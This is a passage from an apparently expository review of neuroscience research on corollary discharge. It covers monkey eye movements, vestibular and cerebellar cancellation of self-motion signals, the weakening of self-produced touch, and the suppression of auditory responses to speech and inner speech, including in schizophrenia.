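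(10, 10) − (10, 0) = (0, 10)

The correct second saccade is therefore straight up. If the first saccade stops one degree short, the second should go up and one degree right. A monkey with no information about its first saccade would move its eyes 10 degrees right and 10 up, as if they were still at the starting point, and land 10 degrees too far to the right.

Receptors in the eye muscles could in principle provide this information, but earlier experiments that Sommer and Wurtz review make this unlikely. When experimenters displaced a monkey's eye by stimulating the motor neurons of the eye muscles, the monkey did not correct for the displacement, even though the muscle receptors could have registered it. When they stimulated the superior colliculus instead, the monkey corrected fully, even after surgeons had cut the nerves from the muscle receptors.

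In *What the brain stem tells the frontal cortex. II* (2004), Sommer and Wurtz injected the thalamic relay with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. The second saccades then shifted by an average of 19 percent of the error that a complete loss of the signal would cause, or about 1.9 degrees in the example above.

The drug had a larger effect on how well the monkeys adjusted to small variations in their first saccades. The second saccade normally made up for 97 percent of each variation, but only 39 percent with the relay silenced. If the first saccade fell a degree short, the second would now correct for only about 0.4 degrees.

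This is causal evidence for a command copy because the injection disrupted the monkeys' use of information about a movement but not the movement itself. Single saccades were as fast and accurate as before. The errors appeared only when the first saccade went towards the side of the visual field that the silenced cells represent, even though trials in both directions were mixed at random. The monkeys' reaction times and overall performance suffered in both directions, so the drug had some general effects, but these would not produce aiming errors on one side only.

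The deficit was partial, either because the drug missed part of the relay or because other pathways carry similar signals. Sommer and Wurtz had not tested which explanation was correct.

In this task, the signal updates a remembered location and cancels no sensation, so it is a corollary discharge but not an efference copy.

### Vision that anticipates the eye

The same pathway also affects how neurons respond to visual input. A visual neuron's receptive field is the region in which a stimulus can make the neuron fire. Fukutomi and Carlson describe neurons in the parietal cortex that normally respond 70 milliseconds after a stimulus appears there. When a saccade is about to bring a stimulus into the receptive field, these neurons start firing 80 milliseconds before the eyes move, so they must receive information about the saccade in advance.

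Some neurons in the frontal eye field also shift their sensitivity before a saccade to where their receptive field will be after it. Sommer and Wurtz flashed lights in a neuron's current receptive field, at its future location, and halfway between. Just before the saccade, sensitivity rose at the future location but did not change at the halfway point, so it jumped instead of sweeping across the gap. Silencing the thalamic relay reduced the response at the future location by about half, and only for saccades to the affected side. The neurons still responded as strongly as before to stimuli in their ordinary receptive field.

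Sommer and Wurtz suggest that these shifts help the world look stable while the eyes jump. Their experiments measured neurons and eye movements, not what the monkeys perceived, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Turning the head and being turned

The balance organs of the inner ear detect rotation, linear acceleration and tilt. *Vestibular and Multi-Sensory Influences Upon Self-Motion Perception* explains that nerve fibres from the organs that detect rotation respond identically when a monkey turns its head and when an experimenter turns it. At the next stage, the vestibular nuclei in the brainstem, many neurons respond about 70 percent less to the monkey's own movements than to passive ones. *Neural substrates of perception in the vestibular thalamus during natural self-motion* reports that the neurons carrying balance signals from the thalamus to the cortex respond even more selectively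 to passive motion.

These brainstem neurons help drive reflexes that steady the body. If they responded fully to a voluntary turn, the reflexes would resist it, much as a fly's optomotor reflex would resist the fly's own turns. But another reflex, which rotates the eyes against the head to keep the gaze steady, needs the full signal during voluntary movement too. The brain therefore has to cancel the signal in one pathway and preserve it in another. Zobeiri and Cullen (2024), in *Cerebellar Purkinje cells combine sensory and motor information*, point out that damping the signal at the endings of the incoming nerve fibres, as crickets do with their own song, would cause a serious problem.

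The cancellation also has to spare outside motion that occurs during a voluntary movement. Brooks and Cullen (2013), in *The primate cerebellum selectively encodes unexpected self-motion*, tested this in the rostral fastigial nucleus, a cerebellar output nucleus that sends signals to the vestibular nuclei and the spinal cord. They rotated monkeys on a turntable while the animals moved voluntarily. The neurons responded to the turntable about as strongly as when the monkeys kept still. Neurons that track the head responded 68 percent less to the voluntary part of the motion, and neurons that track the body responded 71 percent less. The cricket's gate, by contrast, weakens outside sounds along with the cricket's own song.

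### Cancellation only when the neck agrees

A monkey can control its own motion without triggering this cancellation. Roy and Cullen had a monkey steer its rotating chair with a wheel, and neurons in the vestibular nuclei still responded reliably to the motion of its head. In 2004 they varied how closely the monkey's actual head movement matched the intended one. *A unified internal model theory to resolve the paradox* summarises their result as showing that cancellation depends on whether signals from receptors in the neck match the prediction.

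Neither half of this comparison has any effect alone. *Rapid adaptation of multisensory integration in vestibular pathways* (Carriot, Jamali and Cullen, 2015) reports that these neurons' responses do not change with passive stimulation of the neck receptors, or with a command to turn the head when a restraint keeps it still.

When a monkey tries to turn its head but the head is blocked, the firing of neurons in the vestibular nuclei does not change. If these nuclei simply subtracted a prediction from the balance signal, the neurons should respond as if the head had turned the other way, just as a command without its usual result reveals the negative image in the electric fish. The brain seems to compare expected and actual neck feedback first, and to cancel the balance signal only if the two match.

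This would also explain why the turntable did not interfere. It rotated the head and body together, so the angle between them changed only as the monkey intended. The neck feedback still matched the prediction, so the brain could cancel the signal from the monkey's own movement while still registering the turntable's motion.

### Relearning under load

If cancellation depends on a match between expected and actual sensory feedback, it should stop when a familiar movement turns out differently. Brooks, Carriot and Cullen (2015), in *Learning to expect the unexpected*, trained monkeys to turn their heads between two targets 50 degrees apart. After at least 20 normal turns, a motor began to resist the movement in proportion to head speed, which roughly halved the peak speed.

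Neurons in the fastigial nucleus that had barely responded to voluntary turns now responded almost as strongly as they did to passive ones. Over about 50 movements, the monkeys learned to push harder. Their heads regained normal speed, and the neurons' responses shrank at a similar rate. Brooks and colleagues then occasionally switched the load off for a single movement. When they did, the head turned much too fast and the neurons again responded strongly.

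They interpret these responses as prediction errors, but the size of the responses doesn't fit a simple subtraction. Sensitivity here means the change in firing, in spikes per second, for each degree per second of head speed. It was 0.35 for passive motion and 0.10 for normal active motion, so cancellation removed 0.25 spikes per second for each degree per second of expected speed. If the neurons always subtracted that amount, their measured sensitivity would be 0.35 − 0.25/*k* when the head moved at a fraction *k* of the expected speed.

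| Situation | *k* | Sensitivity if the brain subtracts | Sensitivity measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal active movement | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Load just added | about 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.28 |
| After about 50 loaded movements | about 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Load removed for one movement | nearly 2 | about 0.22 | 0.33 |

The second row is the most informative. A head that moves more slowly than expected should produce a negative residual, but the neurons responded in the same direction as they do to passive motion, and to nearly all of the movement, not just the unexpected part. This fits Roy and Cullen's finding that a mismatch stops the cancellation. A strong response therefore shows that something unexpected has happened, but not how far the movement fell short of the prediction or exceeded it.

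Brooks and colleagues also conclude that the monkeys' brains updated their forward model. After training, the monkeys issued stronger commands. The old forward model would have predicted a very fast turn from these commands, so the neurons should have kept responding. This reasoning assumes that the prediction is based on the command sent to the muscles. The brain might instead compare the actual movement with the intended one, as in Powers's proposal that a command sets a target for the senses. The two would then match as soon as the head regained its normal speed, and only the force of the command would need to change, not the prediction. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

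Astronauts experience a much larger change in the results of their own movements. Carriot and colleagues report that nearly 70 percent have space motion sickness or difficulty controlling their movements. They attribute this to the brain still predicting the sensations a movement would cause under Earth's gravity. The symptoms ease within hours or days, and return when the astronauts land and gravity no longer matches the brain's new prediction.

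The inputs the brain uses for this comparison can also change. When an animal loses a balance organ, neurons in the vestibular nuclei soon start responding to passive stimulation of the neck. Over several weeks, they also start responding to commands to move the head when a restraint blocks the movement. The command signal must therefore be able to reach these neurons, even though it has no visible effect on them in a healthy animal.

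### Where the prediction may come from

The most likely source of the cancelling signal is the anterior vermis, a strip along the middle of the cerebellum. Its output cells, Purkinje cells, inhibit neurons in the fastigial and vestibular nuclei. Zobeiri and Cullen recorded from 63 Purkinje cells in two monkeys. As a population, the cells responded over 80 percent less to active head turns than to passive ones.

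Zobeiri and Cullen tested whether these cells receive motor commands by using a brake to stop the head without warning on fewer than 5 percent of trials. About 80 percent of the Purkinje cells tested responded to the blocked command. The average response began about 20 milliseconds before the attempted movement, too early for sensory feedback to have caused it. The sum of a cell's responses to a blocked command and to passive motion predicted its response to active motion fairly well.

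About 40 percent of these Purkinje cells reversed their response, firing less during active movement where they had fired more during passive movement, or the opposite. The reversal matters because Purkinje cells inhibit their targets. If they only responded less during active movement, their targets would receive a weaker signal, when cancelling the input from the ear would take a stronger one. In a model that combined reversed cells with cells that did not reverse, about 40 Purkinje cells reproduced the activity of a target neuron. Without the reversed cells, the cancellation would have needed more than 200.

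The target neurons do not respond to blocked commands, so in the model the command signals from all the Purkinje cells that feed a target must add up to zero. If each Purkinje cell simply added its command and sensory signals, the target would respond equally to active and passive movement, which it doesn't. The model could match both results only because the recorded cells departed somewhat from exact addition. The real circuit probably does more than add, and the comparison with neck feedback is an obvious candidate for the additional step.

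Zobeiri and Cullen did not silence these cells to see whether the cancellation disappeared. Their evidence that the anterior vermis supplies the cancellation is therefore weaker than the evidence for the eye-movement pathway, where Sommer and Wurtz blocked the signal and measured the result.

### A part of the cerebellum that cancels nothing

The nodulus and uvula lie at the other end of the same strip. Many researchers assumed that Purkinje cells there also removed the effects of voluntary movement. One influential account treated the region as a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines a prediction with new measurements, weighting each by its reliability. In this account, motor commands provide part of the prediction.

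In *Ground-truth encoding of self-motion in the primate cerebellar nodulus and uvula*, Mildren and Cullen (2026) tested the assumption in two monkeys. The monkeys moved their heads forwards and backwards for a reward, and the experimenters then moved the monkeys' heads in the same way. Across 95 Purkinje cells, the mean sensitivity to acceleration in each cell's preferred direction was 19.8 spikes per second per m/s² in both conditions.

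Cells that responded strongly to passive movement also tended to respond strongly to active movement, and sensitivity to one accounted for 77 percent of the variation in sensitivity to the other. This suggests that the averages weren't equal merely because some cells' sensitivity rose while others' fell. In 52 cells tested during both kinds of movement at once, firing followed the head's total motion.

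Mildren and Cullen also held the head still while the monkeys tried to move it. The 60 cells they tested did not change their firing when the attempt began. This result alone would not rule out a role for the motor command, because cells in the vestibular nuclei also don't respond to blocked commands, yet their responses are strongly cancelled during real movement. But the cells Mildren and Cullen tested also responded equally to active and passive movement, which makes a role for the command unlikely.

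The cells also tracked the head's tilt while the head was still. In 38 cells, the mean firing rate with the head tilted up was 42.4 spikes a second after the experimenters had moved it there and 44.4 after the monkey had, which was not a statistically significant difference.

An earlier study of rats did find different responses to active and passive movement in this region. Mildren and Cullen point out that the rats' active movements contained much higher frequencies and stimulated the neck, while the passive rotation of their whole bodies barely did. Differences in movement also weaken the comparison with the anterior vermis, since Zobeiri and Cullen studied turns to the left and right while Mildren and Cullen studied forward and backward motion and tilt. But neurons that receive output from the anterior vermis also respond less to active than to passive motion of those latter kinds, so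 the type of movement probably does not fully explain the difference.

Mildren and Cullen call the output of the nodulus and uvula a "ground truth". No prediction of the monkey's own movement has been subtracted from this output, but it does differ from the raw signal from the ear. The otolith organs, which detect linear acceleration, respond in the same way to a tilt and to a change of speed, and the nodulus and uvula use information about rotation to tell the two apart. Nearly all the cells tested also responded to signals from neck receptors.

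### Why keep both signals

Some of the body's adjustments depend on its total motion, whether or not the animal caused it. If a monkey deliberately leans forward by 20 degrees and the prediction is accurate, the prediction error is zero, just as it would be if the monkey had stayed upright. But the muscles that hold the body up have to work harder during the lean. Heart rate and breathing also have to adjust to posture changes, including deliberate ones. A brain that kept only the prediction error would have no basis for these adjustments, and an AI monitor that stored only residuals would lose the same kind of information.

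The brain could in principle recover the total by adding the prediction back, because (*s* − *p*) + *p* = *s*. But every region that needed the total would need an exact copy of the prediction. The cancellation would also have to be a true subtraction, and the load experiment suggests it is not.

An uncancelled signal could also help the brain check its predictions. Like the residual, the total alone would not show whether a prediction was wrong or something outside had moved the animal, but the brain could compare it with other evidence, such as vision. Mildren and Cullen suggest that the nodulus and uvula give the brain a reference for checking its predictions, though their recordings do not test whether it makes that comparison. Damage to this region makes both people and monkeys sway and fall in all directions. This would be expected if the brain had lost its estimate of how the body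 is moving, but the damage also disrupts eye movements and could affect balance in other ways.

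## Human touch: why self-produced contact feels weaker

Brain recordings show how a monkey's neurons respond to a movement, but only people can report what they felt. Most people know that they cannot tickle themselves. Experiments with robots have confirmed that a touch people produce on their own skin usually feels weaker than the same touch from an outside source. Researchers disagree about how much of this weakening comes from predicting the touch, and some argue that prediction makes an expected touch feel stronger.

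### Tickling by robot

In ordinary self-touch, an experimenter cannot alter what happens between the movement and the sensation. Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999), in *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, therefore linked the two with a pair of robots. Participants moved one robot's arm with their left hand, and the other robot copied the movement, drawing a piece of soft foam across their right palm. For comparison, a robot sometimes moved the foam without the participants' input. Participants rated the touch as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant when they produced it themselves.

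The experimenters then delayed the foam by 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds, or rotated its path by 30, 60 or 90 degrees relative to the hand's. The touch became steadily more tickly as the delay grew to 200 milliseconds and as the rotation grew to 90 degrees. In every version, the left hand made the same movement and the right palm received the same stimulus. The weakening must therefore have depended on how well the touch matched the movement, because a gate that weakened all touch during movement would have weakened every version equally. Blakemore and colleagues propose that a forward model predicts the touch, and that tickliness is proportional to the prediction error.

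People can learn to expect a new delay between their movement and the touch it produces. Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson (2019), in *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, used a similar pair of robots to stroke people's forearms, either as soon as the people moved or 150 milliseconds later. After exposure to the delay, participants chose the delayed stroke as the more ticklish less often than before. Kilteni and Ehrsson (2024), in *Dynamic changes in somatosensory and cerebellar activity mediate temporal recalibration of self-touch*, report that such exposure also reduces the weakening of self-touch. The electric fish similarly learned to cancel whatever reliably followed its command.

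*The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 1999) reports a brain-scanning study of six people that looked for the areas involved. A rod with foam on it stroked the left palm, moved either by the participant's right hand or by the experimenter from outside the scanner. In half of the conditions, the foam did not reach the palm. The secondary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, was less active during self-produced touch than during touch from the experimenter, after allowing for the separate effects of movement and touch. Part of the right cerebellum was less active when a movement produced a touch than when it did not.

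Activity in the cerebellum also predicted activity in the thalamus and the somatosensory cortex, but only when the touch was self-produced. Blakemore and colleagues take this as evidence that the cerebellum predicts the touch and supplies the signal that weakens it. The scans are weaker evidence than the ratings, because correlated activity does not show which area influenced which. Participants also heard through earphones which condition was about to start, so they knew when a movement would produce no touch, and it isn't obvious why a forward model would have registered an error then.

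### Matching a force

In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) measured force in newtons instead of using ratings (one newton is roughly the weight of a small apple). A motor pressed on the tip of each participant's resting left index finger for three seconds, with a force between 0.5 and 2.75 newtons. The participant then tried to reproduce the force by pressing on the same finger with the right index finger, through a force sensor. All 12 participants also tried to reproduce the force with a joystick that controlled the motor.

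Participants matched the force fairly accurately with the joystick but consistently pressed too hard when they pressed directly. When the force they produced was plotted against the original force, the line for direct pressing started 0.53 newtons higher than the joystick line and was 49 percent steeper. If the joystick matches had been exact, a person pressing directly would have used about 2 newtons to match 1, and about 3.5 to match 2. Their own press would then have felt between 50 and 57 percent as strong as the same force from the motor.

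People knew they were causing the force in both tasks. But moving a joystick doesn't normally press on one's other hand, while pushing one finger against another does. Roy and Cullen found a similar result when their monkey steered its chair with a wheel.

Shergill and colleagues used the same effect to explain why fights escalate. In each pair of people, a motor first pressed on one person's finger with 0.25 newtons. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger. Each was told to match the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose in all six pairs, by 38 percent a turn on average and by 3.2 newtons over eight turns. One's own press feels weaker, so each person used more force than they had received to make the two presses feel equal.

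The escalation is less specific evidence for prediction than the matching task, because movement makes any touch on the moving limb harder to feel, and a person who presses on someone else's finger feels the force only in the finger that is pressing. In the matching task, the force that felt too weak was on a finger at rest.

### The case that prediction strengthens touch

Many theories outside research on movement hold that expectation strengthens perception rather than weakens it. A word on a bad telephone line is easier to make out if the listener expects it, and perception that leans towards likely events will be right more often. In *The Perceptual Prediction Paradox*, Press, Kok and Yon (2019) contrast these theories with those in which the brain suppresses what it expects so that new information stands out. They argue that the two kinds of theory are incompatible in their current form.

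Some evidence from vision suggests that the brain strengthens the signals it expects. *Action sharpens sensory representations of expected outcomes* reports that researchers could more easily tell what people were seeing from their brain activity when the image matched the action they were performing. In those cases, activity fell in places tuned to other stimuli. Lower activity can therefore accompany a clearer representation, which is another reason to interpret the scans of self-tickling cautiously.

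*Action enhances predicted touch* (Thomas, Yon and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments on how movement affects the perception of touch, each with 30 people. In the first, participants moved the right index finger down towards the left one, and a device tapped the left finger. In some blocks the right finger hit a button, and in others it only passed a motion sensor. Each block also included trials with a cue not to move. Participants judged whether each tap was stronger than a standard tap. Their answers gave the force, on a seven-step scale, at which the two felt equal. A higher value means that the taps felt weaker compared with the standard.

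With the button, the number was 4.73 when people moved and 4.35 when they kept still, so the taps felt weaker during movement, as is usual. Without it, the numbers were 3.82 and 4.45, so the taps felt stronger during movement. Thomas and colleagues suggest that in earlier experiments the touch on the right finger had affected judgements about the left one, and that general suppression rather than prediction explained many of the results.

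Their other two experiments varied expectation directly. Participants learned that one movement led to a tap on the left index finger and another to a tap on the middle finger. The pairing always held in training but held on only two thirds of the test trials. Taps on the expected finger felt slightly stronger in both experiments (3.72 against 3.93, and 4.08 against 4.28). A forward model that weakened expected touch would have made them feel weaker.

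These differences are small, and part of them may come from a habit of answering "stronger" after an expected tap. To check, Thomas and colleagues modelled the choices and reaction times from their last experiment. Allowing for this habit improved the fit by 191 points on a standard measure, allowing for a change in the sensory evidence improved it by 9, and allowing for both improved it by 235. Including the sensory change also raised the share of variance between participants that the model explained from 15 to 32 percent. The effect is probably partly perceptual.

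### The reply

Job and colleagues (2023), in *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*, suspected that the comparison with trials on which people had to hold still was misleading. Holding back a movement might itself weaken touch, making touch during movement seem strong by contrast. They ran three preregistered experiments, again with 30 people in each, and added blocks in which participants relaxed. The tap on the left finger was always 2 newtons. The table lists their results with one from *Efference Copy Is Necessary for the Attenuation of Self-Generated Touch* (Kilteni, Engeler and Ehrsson, 2020), which compared active with passive movement.

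| What the right hand does | Command to touch the left finger? | Contact on the right finger? | Touch on the left finger, compared with rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps and makes contact | Yes | Yes | Weaker |
| Moves, and never makes contact | No | No | No clear difference |
| Taps, but unexpectedly misses | Yes | No | Weaker, by about two thirds as much |
| Passively moves into contact | No | Yes | No difference |
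| Holds still after a "do not move" cue | Withheld | No | Slightly weaker |

The result in the last row probably explains why touch felt stronger in Thomas and colleagues' first experiment. Touch felt 0.05 to 0.09 newtons weaker after the cue not to move than at rest. Movement without contact made touch feel stronger than after that cue, but not stronger than at rest.

The missed taps show that double contact can't fully explain the weakening. On 80 percent of trials the right finger hit a sensor. On the others the sensor had retracted without the participant's knowledge, so the right finger met nothing while the left finger received its tap as usual. The tap still felt about 0.14 newtons weaker than at rest, compared with 0.21 when the right finger hit the sensor. Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006), in *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*, had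 already found weakening when fingers unexpectedly missed. They concluded that the brain predicts the touch rather than merely reinterpreting it afterwards as self-made.

The weakening varies greatly with the task. It was 10 to 13 percent of the force for these brief taps, but Shergill and colleagues found that it was nearly half for three-second presses.

Job and colleagues discuss the experiments on expected and unexpected fingers less fully. They object that, without a resting condition, nobody can tell whether the expected taps were strengthened or the unexpected ones weakened. They are right, but in either case the expected taps felt stronger than the unexpected ones, which subtraction does not predict. They argue more convincingly that the link between movement and finger was arbitrary and the hands never touched. Such a link produced no weakening in their own experiments, so Thomas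 and colleagues may have measured a different kind of expectation from the one involved in self-touch.

Job and colleagues also cite their own earlier experiments, in which people felt self-touch as stronger and more ticklish when it violated their expectations. Thomas and colleagues also object to this sort of evidence, because expected touches are usually the most frequent ones and repetition alone can reduce a response. A fairer test would use real contact between the hands and make some touches more likely than others without repeating them more often.

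### Weaker and less precise

Movement also suppresses touch in general, and this seems to be separate from the weakening of self-touch. Kilteni and Ehrsson (2022), in *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena*, measured both in one experiment. Movement made people less precise in judging touch, an effect called gating, whether they or a machine had produced the touch. Only self-produced touch also felt weaker. The two effects did not interact, and people who showed more of one did not tend to show more of the other.

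The weakening also begins before contact. Cemeljic, Job and Kilteni (2024), in *Predictions of bimanual self-touch determine the temporal tuning of somatosensory perception*, applied forces to the left index finger at different moments while the right hand reached towards it. The forces felt progressively weaker during the reach, weakest at the moment of self-touch, and normal again after the movement ended. They did not feel weaker during similar reaches when people had no reason to expect self-touch. A machine produced the forces, so the weakening extends to external touches that arrive close in time to the expected self-touch.

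Researchers on the other side concede part of this. *Action Biases Perceptual Decisions Toward Expected Outcomes* argues that prediction strengthens the perception of expected results in vision, but acknowledges studies, less open to the usual objections, in which expected results of an action did seem weaker. Thomas and colleagues also say their results do not rule out predictive weakening, and suggest that prediction can strengthen or weaken perception, depending on the circumstances.

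### Subtraction or division

Good evidence shows that self-touch feels weaker, and Thomas and colleagues reproduced the effect when the fingers made contact. The claim that the brain always subtracts what it predicts has much less support. If the brain fully subtracted an accurate prediction, no sensation would remain, yet people still feel their own touch. The brain could subtract only part of the prediction, or use the prediction to scale the sensation down.

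*Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* presents a computational model of the force-matching task in which the prediction scales down the sensation of self-touch. Because the prediction is noisy, the model implies that self-touch should vary more from trial to trial than external touch, and force-matching data fit this. The extra variability is good evidence that a prediction is involved, but on its own it would not distinguish scaling from partial subtraction, since both would pass on the noise.

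Subtraction and division would give different results if an outside touch coincided with one's own. Suppose a person presses on their own finger with 2 newtons and feels 1, and someone else then adds 1 newton at the same spot. If the brain subtracts half of the prediction, the person feels 3 − 1 = 2 newtons, so the whole added newton gets through. If the brain divides by two, the person feels 1.5 newtons, so half of the outside touch is lost, much as the cricket's gate suppresses outside sounds.

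## Speech, inner speech and hearing voices

The sound of a voice depends on fine movements of the lips, tongue and larynx, so it is harder to predict than the press of one finger on another. But people have practised speaking since infancy, and according to Whitford and Ford, speaking suppresses responses in the auditory cortex more than other actions do. Some researchers think that inner speech produces a similar suppression, and that some people hear voices because this process fails.

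### Talking and listening

In the standard experiment, a person repeatedly says a short sound such as "ah" and later listens to a recording of it. About a tenth of a second after each sound begins, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative wave called the N1, which is larger for louder sounds. The N1 is smaller when people speak than when they hear the recording, as if their live voice were quieter.

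If the brain dampened its response to all sound during speech, that would be enough to explain this. To test whether the brain also predicts what the voice will sound like, Behroozmand and Larson (2011), in *Error-dependent modulation of speech-induced auditory suppression for pitch-shifted voice feedback*, raised the pitch at which 22 people heard their own voices as they spoke. With no change in pitch, the N1 was 52 percent smaller during speaking than during listening. The reduction was 37 percent when they raised the pitch by half a semitone, 41 percent for one semitone, 26 percent for two and 5 percent for four.

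The altered voice began at the same moment in every version, so a gate that only followed the timing of speech would have weakened all five responses equally. The altered sounds also did not simply attract more attention, because the N1 did not change systematically with pitch when people listened to the recordings. The brain must therefore have had information about the expected pitch. Whether suppression declines smoothly as the error grows is less certain, because during speaking only the response to the four-semitone shift differed significantly from the others.

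Suppression also depends on what people are saying. *Speech target modulates speaking induced suppression in auditory cortex* (Ventura, Nagarajan and Houde, 2009) reports less suppression as utterances became faster and more complex, possibly because such speech is harder to predict. *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech* (Whitford, Jack and colleagues, 2017) discusses recordings in which suppression was strongest for vowels close to the speaker's usual pronunciation. A forward model that received the exact command should predict unusual vowels as accurately as usual ones. The prediction may therefore represent the sound the speaker is aiming for, the kind of target that Powers described.

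Scalp recordings combine signals from areas that behave differently. *Human Auditory Cortical Activation during Self-Vocalization* (Greenlee, Jackson and colleagues, 2011) used electrodes inside the skulls of surgical patients and found suppression only in limited parts of the auditory cortex. A smaller number of sites responded more strongly during speech. *Speech-induced suppression and vocal feedback sensitivity in human cortex* reports that, in 35 other patients, the most suppressed sites also tended to react most strongly when people heard their own voice with a delay. This suggests that suppression helps speakers notice errors, although *Multiple processes of vocal sensory-motor interaction in primate auditory cortex* questions whether suppression and sensitivity to errors share one mechanism.

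### The source of the signal

Khalilian-Gourtani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Corollary Discharge Circuit in Human Speech*, looked for the origin of the suppression in eight patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. The patients said the same 50 words in five tasks: repeating a word, reading it, naming a picture, finishing a sentence and answering a spoken description.

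Khalilian-Gourtani and colleagues used Granger causality to estimate which areas influenced which. One signal "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve predictions of the other. They applied this test to every pair of active electrodes in 100-millisecond windows, then grouped connections whose strength rose and fell together.

In all five tasks, one group of connections ran from the speech motor cortex to the auditory cortex and peaked, on average, about 107 milliseconds before the patient spoke. Most of this signal came from the ventral precentral gyrus, the lower part of the motor cortex. It did not appear in three of the patients when they only listened to words. Auditory sites that received more of the signal also showed more suppression during speech. The correlation was 0.43, so signal strength accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in suppression between sites.

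The timing and direction fit a corollary discharge. But Granger causality measures prediction, and a deeper structure driving both areas at different delays could produce the same pattern. Khalilian-Gourtani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out sources below the cortex. Nobody silenced the motor area to see whether suppression disappeared, as Sommer and Wurtz silenced the relay in monkeys.

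### A command with no sound

Inner speech is the silent production of words in the mind. If it is a form of speaking without moving the mouth, it resembles the "fictive" movements of paralysed animals. However, researchers have no recording of the command in inner speech, so they have to trust that people are following instructions.

Inner speech also produces no sound that could evoke an N1, so Whitford and colleagues played a sound to their participants. The 42 participants watched a line move across a screen towards a fixed line. When the lines met, they imagined saying "ba" or "bi" and simultaneously heard a recorded voice say one of the two. In other blocks they only listened.

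The N1 was 0.39 standard deviations smaller when the imagined and heard syllables matched than when they differed, and 0.43 smaller than when people only listened. (These are standard deviations of the within-person differences.) When the syllables differed, the N1 was almost the same as during listening alone. In later work by the same group, the suppression disappeared when the sound came a few hundred milliseconds before or after the imagined syllable.

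One objection is that imagining a syllable takes attention away from the sound. Whitford and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect the comparison with listening, because people listened in separate blocks with a different task. Reduced attention cannot easily explain the difference between matching and mismatching syllables, because those trials came from the same blocks in random order and participants could not know which syllable they would hear.

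Whitford and colleagues also ran the experiment with 30 people who spoke the syllables softly aloud. Matching syllables again produced a smaller N1 than mismatching ones, but the N1 was smallest when people only listened, the opposite of the usual result. The researchers suggest that even matching syllables violated the speakers' predictions because the recording was louder and in someone else's voice. This after-the-fact explanation is plausible, but it requires predictions to be less detailed in inner speech than in speech aloud.

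### Imagining or expecting

The philosopher S. Patel raised a more difficult objection in 2022. Preparing to imagine "ba" might make people expect to hear "ba", even though both sounds are equally likely, and that expectation might reduce the N1 even without inner speech.

Whitford, Godwin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression* by showing 70 people "ba", "bi" or "fo" before each sound and asking them to remember the syllable without imagining saying it. The N1 was no smaller when the remembered syllable matched the sound. If anything, it was slightly larger than after "fo", which people never heard. The researchers estimated a probability of only about 3 percent that the cue had produced even half the N1 difference between matching and mismatching syllables that they had found with inner speech.

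This makes simple priming an unlikely explanation, but different groups of people did the two tasks. Whitford and colleagues also did not ask participants which syllable they expected, so the cue may not have created the expectation Patel had in mind. A stronger test would give the same people both tasks and measure their expectations. It would also help if a different laboratory ran the test, since the original finding and this defence of it come from largely the same group.

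There is some evidence of a motor signal before inner speech. Whitford and Ford cite a slow wave that resembles the one before spoken words. However, Whitford and colleagues note that the wave also appeared when people were only waiting to listen, and suggest that it reflected anticipation in that case.

### Suppression in schizophrenia

Many people with schizophrenia hear voices when nobody is speaking. In 1978 the psychiatrist Irwin Feinberg suggested that a failure of corollary discharge might blur the distinction between self and world, and others have applied his idea to hearing voices. If the signal that normally accompanies inner speech fails, people might experience their own verbal thoughts as coming from outside.

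According to Whitford and Ford, more than a dozen talk-and-listen experiments have found weaker suppression in people with schizophrenia or at high risk of it. The link with hearing voices in particular is less consistent. In *Corollary discharge dysfunction in auditory verbal hallucinations*, Sonnelid, Boden and colleagues (2026) compared 14 patients who heard voices daily with 15 healthy people. Speaking reduced the N1 by an average of 0.10 microvolts in the patients and 1.43 in the healthy group. The difference was 0.64 standard deviations, but with so few people it was not statistically significant.

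Among the 14 patients, those with more severe voices had less suppression (a correlation of −0.54). With so few patients, the true relationship could be anything from almost none to very strong, and several earlier studies found no relationship. Sonnelid and colleagues suggest that those studies used symptom scales that were too general.

All of these experiments tested speech aloud, but the theory is about silent speech. Whitford, Chung and colleagues therefore gave the imagined-syllable task to 55 patients who currently heard voices, 44 who did not, and 43 healthy people (*Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, 2025). The table shows how the N1 changed, with effect sizes in standard deviations.

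| Group | Matching syllable, compared with listening | Matching, compared with mismatching | Mismatching, compared with listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people (43) | Smaller (0.38) | Smaller (0.33) | No clear difference (0.08) |
| Patients who hear voices (55) | Larger (0.41) | Larger (0.34) | No clear difference (0.18) |
| Patients who do not currently hear voices (44) | No clear difference (0.09) | Larger (0.45) | Smaller (0.43) |

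The patients were evidently doing the task, because otherwise their N1 would have been the same in all three conditions. Two results differed from what Whitford and colleagues had predicted. They expected patients without current voices to have results like those of healthy people, but these patients' suppression was abnormal too. Of these 44 patients, 28 had heard voices in the past, but their results did not differ clearly from those of the 15 with no recorded history of voices. Abnormal suppression therefore cannot be sufficient for hearing voices.

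They also expected the voice-hearers to show no suppression, but instead found a larger response to matching syllables. A missing prediction would not produce this. If the prediction *p* is zero, the residual *s* − *p* is just *s*, the same as during listening, so something must have strengthened the response. Whitford and colleagues suggest that inner speech makes matching sounds more noticeable to these patients. They also discuss the "strong priors" hypothesis, in which expectations become so powerful that people perceive things that are not there. One proposal links this hypothesis to corollary discharge, whose failure would lead the brain to rely too heavily on other expectations.

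Across all the patients, more severe voices were weakly associated with less suppression of matching syllables (a correlation of about 0.22). Patients with voices took higher doses of antipsychotic drugs, but dose did not correlate significantly with the N1 differences.

### Whether the voices are inner speech

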